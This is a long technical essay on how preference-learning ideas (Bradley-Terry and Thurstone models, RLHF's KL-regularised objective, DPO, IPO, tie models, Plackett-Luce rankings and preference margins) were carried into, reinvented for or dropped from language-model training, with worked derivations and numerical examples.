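# Early preference-learning ideas in language-model training: what persisted, what was reinvented and what was dropped

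## How preference learning reached language models

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what people want from their choices and judgements. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. The standard version of this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF draws on about a century of work in psychology, economics, decision analysis and robotics, but language-model developers adopted only part of that work.

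In this literature, a preference is a ranking of options. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles obey a few rules of consistency, then some utility function has a higher average value, weighted by probability, for whichever gamble the person prefers. One of these rules is that someone who ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C. Elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking chosen questions or offering chosen options. An analyst might ask a traveller whether she would pay £20 to arrive an hour earlier, or a company might show a paid labeller two chatbot answers.

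### The older traditions

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea of scoring outcomes back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be measured on one scale, and Frank Ramsey made the idea quantitative in an essay published in 1931. The word "reward" comes separately from Edward Thorndike's and B. F. Skinner's experiments on animal learning. Control engineers, above all Richard Bellman in the 1950s, supplied the mathematics of maximising a total over time. RLHF combines these ideas, but Lambert and colleagues think they fit together poorly in places. Control engineers worked on problems with a clear definition of success, such as using the least energy, whereas human preferences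 change over time and depend on the setting in which someone asks about them.

Psychologists were the first to turn comparisons into a method of measurement. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that each thing a person judges produces an inner response that varies from moment to moment, and that the person picks whichever thing produces the larger response. How often people pick A over B then shows how far apart A and B lie on a scale. This let Thurstone measure things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model, in which the probability of preferring one option is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Most reward models in RLHF descend from the Bradley-Terry model.

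Economists applied the same model, a fixed value plus random noise, to choices among several options and called it the random utility model. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden tied the fixed part to attributes such as fare and travel time, so that an analyst could predict how many commuters would use a railway before it was built. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning as a "control culture". Economists in the inference culture ask whether the data can be used to distinguish between sets of preferences that would have produced the same choices, while engineers in the control culture usually take the objective as given and ask how to act on it.

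Decision analysts worked with one decision-maker at a time. In their 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa taught analysts to split a hard choice, such as where to build an airport, into criteria. The analyst then asked how much of one criterion the client would give up for another, and combined the answers into a utility function. Around 2000, artificial intelligence researchers began to automate this questioning. Their programs kept a probability distribution over the utility functions a person might have, and chose the question whose answer was expected to improve the final decision most.

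Roboticists often had an expert who could perform a task but could not write down what made the performance good. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming the demonstrator was pursuing it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed algorithms for IRL in 2000. Fitting a reward model to comparisons is a closely related problem, yet Lambert and colleagues found little mention of IRL in the RLHF literature. They attributed this to the engineering path by which a stable version of RLHF emerged.

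Preference learning reached language models through preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from human judgements instead of a hand-written score. In TAMER, an early system, a person scored the program's actions as it ran, and the program learned to predict the scores and used its predictions to choose actions. Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced scores with comparisons in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games and chose the better clip. A reward predictor learned from their choices and supplied the reward used to train the program. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, asking people to choose among four continuations of a text. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that their paper already established much of the vocabulary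 still in use. Later uses of the method included summarisation in 2020, OpenAI's instruction-following model InstructGPT in early 2022, and ChatGPT at the end of that year.

### The pipeline, step by step

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (roughly a word or part of a word). Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

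InstructGPT set the pattern for getting from one to the other.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The developers train the base model to reproduce example answers token by token. At the time of InstructGPT this took on the order of 10,000 examples, most of them written by people.
2. **Comparisons.** The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and labellers rank them or pick the better of two. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts at this stage. Some interfaces record how strong a preference is: Anthropic's early one had an eight-point scale. The developers still reduced each record to one chosen and one rejected answer before training.
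3. **Reward model.** The developers copy the fine-tuned model and change its output from text to a single number, the score r(x,y) of answer y to prompt x. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. In the papers of 2020 to 2022 that Lambert and colleagues reviewed, the resulting models agreed with human judgements about 60 to 75 per cent of the time.
4. **Optimisation.** The language model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

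Reinforcement learning normally deals with long sequences of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Here, a whole answer counts as one action and receives one score, and the next prompt comes from a fixed list regardless of what the model wrote. Little of what control theory developed for handling sequences of actions is therefore needed.

### The objective and its solution

A reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgement, so developers do not let the language model chase its score without limit. They charge for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the same probability after training. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise

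E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, measures how far the two models have drifted apart. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the same answers, and it equals zero when the models agree exactly. The number β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution:

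π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Lambert gives the full proof, which takes a few lines. Both parts of the objective are averages over answers sampled from π, so they combine into the average of r − β·log(π/π₀). Maximising this is the same as dividing it by −β and minimising the result, which is the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β, or equivalently of log( π / (π₀·exp(r/β)) ). Let q be π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, the right-hand side of the solution. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ q) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best π is q.

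To see the effect of β, suppose the starting model gives a dull answer 80 per cent of the time and a good one 20 per cent, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the good answer's probability is multiplied by about 7.4, then renormalised to 65 per cent. With β = 0.5 it rises to 93 per cent, and with β = 10 only to 23 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because dividing by Z cancels it. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its score. Training only approximates the formula, since no computer can sum over every possible answer and the algorithm has to work from samples.

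Rearranging the solution gives the reward as β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, uses this to train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It needs much less compute, and Lambert lists Llama 3 and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it.

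### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

AI judges and rubrics now supplement human comparisons. An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in a person's place. In the best-known early case, Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle from a written list, and its choices became the training data. Later AI judges often score an answer against a rubric, a checklist written for the particular prompt. AI judgements are attractive largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgement under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but pass systematic biases on to the model.

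The other substitute is the checkable reward, which works where a program can test the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the RLHF objective with a checking function in place of the reward model, giving a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It also calls the method an improvement on RLHF that needs no human feedback. That is true for mathematics, but the method does not help with tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, for which nobody has a checking function.

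Much of the effort has nonetheless shifted to checkable rewards. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of training. DeepSeek's developers deliberately kept their optimisation procedure ordinary, and in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) they credit essentially all of their gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of synthetic tasks and environments. The KL penalty has also become less common. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed it as training runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit, and the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs did not use it either.

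Human comparisons are still used, mostly in the part of training that shapes conversation. NVIDIA documents the practice better than most companies. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its researchers trained a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, on two collections of human preferences plus synthetic safety data. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), they used such a model to compare every pair of answers the language model gave to a prompt. Training an AI judge on human comparisons and then using it to produce far more comparisons than people could blurs the distinction between human and AI feedback. As of October 2026, NVIDIA was still collecting new preference data, which may include new human judgements. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a specialist "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF on a mixture that includes newly collected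 preferences. The teacher's judge averages scores across a rubric.

Other companies disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. It describes training after the base model in a single sentence, about aligning the assistant's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic evidently still pays people to compare answers, but an outsider cannot tell how much those comparisons affect the finished model.

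### Persisted, reinvented, dropped

The following chapters classify the older ideas one at a time. An idea has *persisted* if published training recipes still use it and citations or a shared derivation connect them to the original work. It was *reinvented* if language-model researchers developed it again without drawing on the earlier work. It was *dropped* if published training recipes do not use it, even if academics still study it. Different parts of the same idea can fall into different categories.

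These tests are not equally reliable. One detailed recipe is enough to show that an idea is in use. Reinvention is harder to establish, because researchers may have met an idea in a lecture or textbook without citing it. "Dropped" is the least certain verdict, and here it means only that no published recipe includes the idea. The makers of the leading models have not published their full training process, and Lambert warns that even the detailed papers may leave out techniques that were used. He also reports that companies regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they probably disclose least about the stage where the older ideas would appear. The published record also leans towards developers who release their models' weights, such as NVIDIA and DeepSeek, whose practices may differ from those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

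## The logistic model of pairwise choice

To train a reward model on comparisons, developers need a formula that turns two scores into a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose score is higher by d wins the comparison with probability

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where σ is the logistic function. An answer with a score of 3 beats an answer with a score of 2 about 73 per cent of the time. If its score rises to 4, it wins 88 per cent of the time. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula depends only on the gap. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds by e, so they are about 2.7 to 1 at a gap of 1 and 7.4 to 1 at a gap of 2.

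### Three routes to the formula

The most common derivation of the logistic model uses a random utility model. Suppose a person comparing answers 1 and 2 perceives their values as r₁ + ε₁ and r₂ + ε₂, and picks the answer with the larger perceived value. The ε terms are independent noise from the Gumbel distribution. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

Fix the first draw at ε₁ = t, and write d for r₁ − r₂. Answer 1 wins if ε₂ is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−t)·e^(−d)). Averaging over t, using the Gumbel density e^(−t)·exp(−e^(−t)), gives

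P(1 beats 2) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp( −e^(−t) · (1 + e^(−d)) ) dt

Now substitute u = e^(−t). The right-hand side becomes the integral of exp(−u·(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The derivation does not specify what the noise represents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the early RLHF papers did not spell this out. In their reading, each labeller has a fixed opinion, equal to the answer's true value plus a personal bias, and the randomness comes from which labeller receives the pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, instead treat each labeller's own choices as noisy. So 73 per cent could mean that 73 people in 100 prefer the answer, or that one person would choose it on 73 occasions in 100. A dataset with one label per pair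 cannot distinguish the two. The derivation also fixes the amount of noise. The rationality parameter b allows for less reliable judges by multiplying d, so a lower b shrinks every gap.

Thurstone's 1927 model has the same structure but uses Gaussian noise, so its win probability follows the cumulative normal curve. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, but Thurstone's model makes large upsets much rarer. At a logistic gap of 6, the weaker answer wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 4,700 under Thurstone. One mislabelled pair therefore distorts the scores more in Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues report that chess statisticians favoured the logistic version because it fitted results better and was easier to work with.

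The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available, an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If vᵢ denotes the odds of choosing option i over a fixed reference option, IIA implies that option i beats option j with probability vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ). Writing each vᵢ as e^(rᵢ) gives the logistic formula.

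### The reward-model loss

Suppose a labeller chose answer y⁺ over answer y⁻. The loss for that comparison is

−log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice, so minimising it over a dataset is maximum-likelihood estimation. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when they differ by 2 in the right direction, and 2.13 when they differ by 2 in the wrong direction. Wrongly ordered pairs change the scores more in training, because the size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make. That probability is 0.12 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.88 for the reversed one.

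Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to compare video clips of one to two seconds. They added up the predicted rewards over each clip and put the two totals into the formula. They credited Bradley and Terry, the choice rule of Luce and Roger Shepard, and the Elo system for rating chess players. Because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, they also adjusted the scores to average zero. InstructGPT applied the same loss to whole answers. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert implements it in one line of code and reports that most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models. Developers have tried many modifications, but none has become standard. For Llama 2, Meta required a larger gap between scores when labellers had expressed a stronger preference, then dropped this requirement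 for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale. The formula itself has persisted, and citations link it to the 1950s.

The kind of data has changed. Statisticians originally used the model to estimate one score for each competitor from many comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, still works this way. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million votes on 130 models, which gives each model more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so a thousand answers yield 500 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of N answers would take at least on the order of N·log N comparisons.

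Reward models avoid the problem by computing the score from the text, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar ones. Sports analysts do the same when they predict a new team's strength from its line-up or funding. The statistician Springall published a version in 1973 in which the score was a weighted sum of such features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Sun and colleagues proved that, under smoothness assumptions, the differences between its scores converge to the true differences as comparisons accumulate.

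### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself. It starts from the rearranged solution in the previous chapter:

r(x,y) = β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels and nobody has to compute Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula:

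P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( β·log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β·log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset. It is the reward-model loss with the language model's probabilities in place of the scores.

The earlier example of a dull and a good answer shows the cancellation. Training with β = 1 and scores of 0 for the dull answer and 2 for the good one moved the good answer from 20 to 65 per cent and the dull one from 80 to 35. The logarithms of the two ratios are about 1.18 for the good answer and −0.82 for the dull one. Each is lower than the original score by log Z, which is about 0.82, so subtracting one from the other cancels log Z and leaves the original difference of 2. From that difference, the logistic formula predicts that people prefer the good answer 88 per cent of the time. Thurstone's formula would work equally well here,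 because it too depends only on the difference.

Rafailov and colleagues took the solution to their objective from earlier work, citing Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal's 2007 paper on controlling robots by reward-weighted regression, a 2019 successor by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues, and two recent papers on language models. For the objective, they cite Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used "KL-control" in 2017 to fine-tune models that generate sequences. They also use Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as probabilistic inference to explain why reinforcement learning can be unstable. These ideas from control theory persisted, and DPO's contribution was to invert the solution so that a reward could be computed from a language model.

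They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one study, people compared its summaries of Reddit posts with those from PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between two answers' probabilities has changed since the start of training. The loss can therefore be low even if both answers have become less likely, provided the rejected one has fallen further, and even if the preferred answer is still the less likely of the two.

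### Why the formula survived

The logistic model has persisted partly for practical reasons. Its loss is smooth, so gradient descent can train any network with it, and the labeller only has to make a choice. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them. Their contractors took three to five seconds per pair.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward would give the same winner. Bradley-Terry training meets this requirement, which they call order consistency, but so do simpler methods. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single answer whether it had won its comparison, then used the classifier's log-odds as the score. Based on more than 12,000 runs with six base models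 and two datasets, they recommend this method as a more flexible alternative to Bradley-Terry. If only ranking matters, the exact shape of the noise is unimportant, and developers lost little by adopting the logistic curve without much debate.

The argument does not fully carry over to training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so the size of the reward gap matters. In the example above, widening the gap from 2 to 4 keeps the ranking the same but raises the good answer's probability from 65 to 93 per cent.

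Economists have long been wary of drawing conclusions from the gaps between scores. Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that choices without noise determine a utility function only up to an increasing transformation. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often people choose the lower-scoring option, so its gaps are only as reliable as its assumption about noise.

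### When the labels are certain

A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of log( p/(1 − p) ), which is 2.2 at 90 per cent, 4.6 at 99 per cent and infinite at 100 per cent. People are rarely certain of a preference, but win rates of 100 per cent are common in the data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that a dataset usually records one comparison per prompt, so the recorded win rate is 100 per cent however close the decision was. No finite gap minimises the loss on such a pair.

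A separate reward model is partly protected because it must fit many conflicting judgements with one network, and developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. In DPO, the growing gap acts directly on the language model. The gap can grow without limit only if the rejected answer's probability falls towards zero, and this happens for any positive β, so the KL penalty no longer constrains the model.

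Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They describe RLHF as relying on two approximations: that scores can replace comparisons, and that a reward model stays accurate on answers it was not trained on. DPO removes the second but still relies on the first. To avoid both, they proposed maximising an objective based on win rates, the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that an answer beats one from a fixed comparison model and Ψ is any non-decreasing function.

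If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. Near-certain preferences dominate because, on the log-odds scale, raising a win rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(p) = p, so the first improvement counts for 0.9 percentage points and the second for 41.

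The average win rate now plays the part of the reward, and it cannot exceed 1. Take two answers of which one always wins, and let the comparison model produce each half the time. The winner's average win rate is three quarters, counting a tie against itself as a half, and the loser's is one quarter. The reward gap is a half instead of infinity. Write h for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula, before multiplying by β. The IPO loss is

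( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 148 and then stops increasing them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's fixed target treats every pair alike, pushing the answers in close calls too far apart and those in clear ones not far enough. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can fit the target perfectly and still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. With β = 0.1, this happens whenever the starting model favoured the rejected answer by more than 148 to 1. IPO loses some information about preference strength but gains stability, which is a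 reasonable trade when each pair has only one label.

### Preferences that no score can represent

Intransitive preferences are a more basic difficulty, because more labels do not help. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A win rate of two thirds requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pair. One person can produce such a cycle when different qualities stand out in different pairs, and a group can produce one even if every member's preferences are transitive.

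Some researchers therefore abandon scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) covers one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, in which developers model the win rate of each pair directly and look for a language model that no other model beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that model would give A, B and C a third of the time each. Earlier researchers studying "duelling bandits", programs that learn from comparisons between actions, already had this solution and called it the von Neumann winner.

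Preferences can give a consistent ranking and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time. Each percentage corresponds to a score gap of 1, so A should beat C 88 per cent of the time under the model. If the true figure is 75 per cent, A still ranks first and C last, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure with triangle-curl. They add up the log-odds round a triangle of three answers, square the total and average it over random triples. When the log-odds are finite, triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They also show that a larger network can remove the error from limited capacity, but not the error from triangle-curl.

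In such cases, the result of training depends on which pairs the developers collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. If nobody had compared A with C in the two-thirds cycle, the fitted scores would predict that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, although the true figure is 33 per cent.

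Pukdee and colleagues also show that the formula is guaranteed to hold when the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources. Developers can arrange this by taking every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The fitted score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the strong model was to write the answer than the weak model. This score fits perfectly, but it measures resemblance to the strong model, which indicates quality only to the extent that the strong model writes better answers.

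Dong and colleagues argue that better representations of text can make the conflict worse. A reward model that cannot tell two answers apart must score them equally, which loses information but also hides cycles. In their experiments on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. In principle, a more detailed model could ignore the extra distinctions and do no worse, so the result is probably due in part to limited data or imperfect fitting.

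Economists test for this problem before they estimate preferences. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that some utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy a condition that rules out cycles. The standard RLHF pipeline has no such test, and its data would rarely allow one. A labeller who ranks several answers in one list cannot report a cycle, and an answer that appears in only one comparison cannot be part of one. Preference data can therefore look consistent just because of how developers collected them.

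## Additions to the comparison model that were worked out twice

The Bradley-Terry formula describes a judge who must pick one of two answers, but labellers can also call two answers equally good, rank several, or say how much better the winner is. The formula also does not account for who is judging or whether one answer is longer than the other. By 2013 statisticians had extended it to cover all of these cases, mostly for taste tests, surveys and sport. Language-model researchers later needed the same extensions, and they took some from the older papers and derived others again.

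### Ties

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that a judge cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α, and declares a tie instead. With d for the score gap, their model is

P(1 beats 2) = σ(d − α)

P(2 beats 1) = σ(−d − α)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 keeps the odds of winning to losing at e^d, as in Bradley-Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

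P(1 beats 2) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2) )

P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−d/2) · P(1 beats 2)

The number ν controls how common ties are. Setting α = log 3 and ν = 1 makes equally good answers tie half the time in both models. If two answers' scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1, the better one wins 75 per cent of the time under Bradley-Terry. Under Rao and Kupper's model it wins 50 per cent of the time, ties 40 per cent and loses 10 per cent. Under Davidson's model the figures are about 40, 46 and 13 per cent.

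These differences matter when developers ignore ties. Suppose the labelling form has no "equal" button, so labellers who see no difference toss a coin. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the better answer then wins 70 per cent of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 0.85 instead of 1.1. If the developers discard the ties, the better answer wins five in six of the remaining comparisons and the fitted gap is 1.6. Under Davidson's model, discarding ties leaves the gap unchanged because wins still outnumber losses by three to one, but coin-tossing halves it. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which generalises Davidson's model, also notes that decisive comparisons still follow the logistic formula only in Davidson's version.

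Developers have usually discarded close pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filtering out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested keeping them. For each sentence, a model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, but adding them to DPO with either of the two tie models did not. The models trained this way translated about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the starting model.

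Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that settling ties by coin toss always shrinks the gap under Rao and Kupper's model, by at most 0.51 when α is log 3. They added a correction to DPO and tested it on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Two AI judges preferred the corrected version in 54 and 56 per cent of the comparisons they decided. The researchers had no human data with ties, so they asked language models to mark the ties among over 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the judge.

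These papers all credit the earlier work they borrow from. Chen and colleagues cite both older models, while Liu and colleagues and *TODO* (2024) cite Rao and Kupper. Chatbot Arena's developers counted a tie as half a win for each side until *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applied the two older models, which it also cites.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side probably did little harm to the results. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses the choices of 303 Viennese students between six universities for a semester abroad. Splitting the "no preference" answers evenly gave the same ranking as a threshold model and almost the same scores, although Cattelan warns that results can differ when ties are common. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), Davidson's model fitted the data worse than simple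 rules of this kind.

### Rankings of several answers

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a ranked list. According to *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025), Robin Plackett and R. Duncan Luce arrived at it independently. The model assumes the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its score. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first 67 per cent of the time and B then beats C 73 per cent of the time, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 49 per cent.

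InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, but its developers did not use this model. They split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons, and applied the ordinary loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning in simulated control, notes that splitting a ranking this way discards its joint structure. In the example above, treating the three pairs as independent gives a 13 per cent probability to circular results, which no ranking can contain.

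Splitting a ranking into pairs does less harm than this suggests. If Plackett–Luce holds, A ranks above B with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever else is on the list, so training on all the pairs still aims at the right scores. But treating 36 pairs from one person's ranking as 36 separate judgements overstates the evidence. InstructGPT's developers ran into this problem when they shuffled pairs from different rankings together. The reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch.

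Later researchers returned to the full Plackett–Luce model and credited its source. In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO for rankings, in which Z(x) cancels as it does for pairs. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits the model to rankings, using each answer's rubric results as features, and cites Plackett's 1975 article.

There is little evidence that listwise training helps. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024) cites earlier work in which Plackett–Luce training beat pairwise training. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a different ranking loss raised the share of hard arithmetic problems solved at the first attempt by at most about one percentage point. Nearly all the benefit came from imitating the top-ranked answer. The model's rankings of its own answers were not very reliable, so a better judge might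 produce a larger gain.

### Strength of preference

A labeller who calls an answer "much better" has given more information than a bare choice. In an ordered-response model, the grade depends on where the noisy score gap falls among a series of thresholds:

P(grade h or lower) = σ(τₕ − d)

where τₕ is the threshold between grade h and the next one up. Suppose there are five grades, from a strong preference for answer 2 to a strong preference for answer 1, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If answer 1 leads by one point, labellers strongly prefer it 27 per cent of the time and mildly prefer it 35 per cent. They call a tie 20 per cent of the time and prefer answer 2 in the other 18. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists an article by Gerhard Tutz from 1986 on Bradley-Terry models with ordered responses, and Alan Agresti adapted two such models to paired comparisons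 in 1992. As Cattelan explains, Rao and Kupper's model is the case with three grades.

Meta's labellers used four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. For *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

−log σ( d − m )

The large version of the margin m was 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the grade, and the small version was a third of that. The reward model's average accuracy on held-out comparisons was 62.5 per cent without a margin, 62.9 with the large one and 63.0 with the small one. The large margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent, but it slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs and pushed scores towards the extremes.

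The margin loss is part of the ordered-response model. If m is the lower threshold of a grade, σ(d − m) is the probability that the labeller prefers the winner at least that strongly. The full model also has an upper threshold, so a verdict of "slightly better" counts as evidence that the gap is small. Meta's loss has no upper threshold and keeps pushing such answers apart, which may partly explain the extreme scores. Chen and colleagues similarly noticed that DPO with a fixed margin has the same loss on clear pairs as their Rao–Kupper version. Subtracting a number from the gap is an obvious step, so the resemblance probably arose independently.

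NVIDIA's researchers instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, and Apple's turned grades into target probabilities such as 95 or 85 per cent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a margin alone helped only slightly on strongly preferred pairs, whose gaps were already large, but helped more when applied to all the data.

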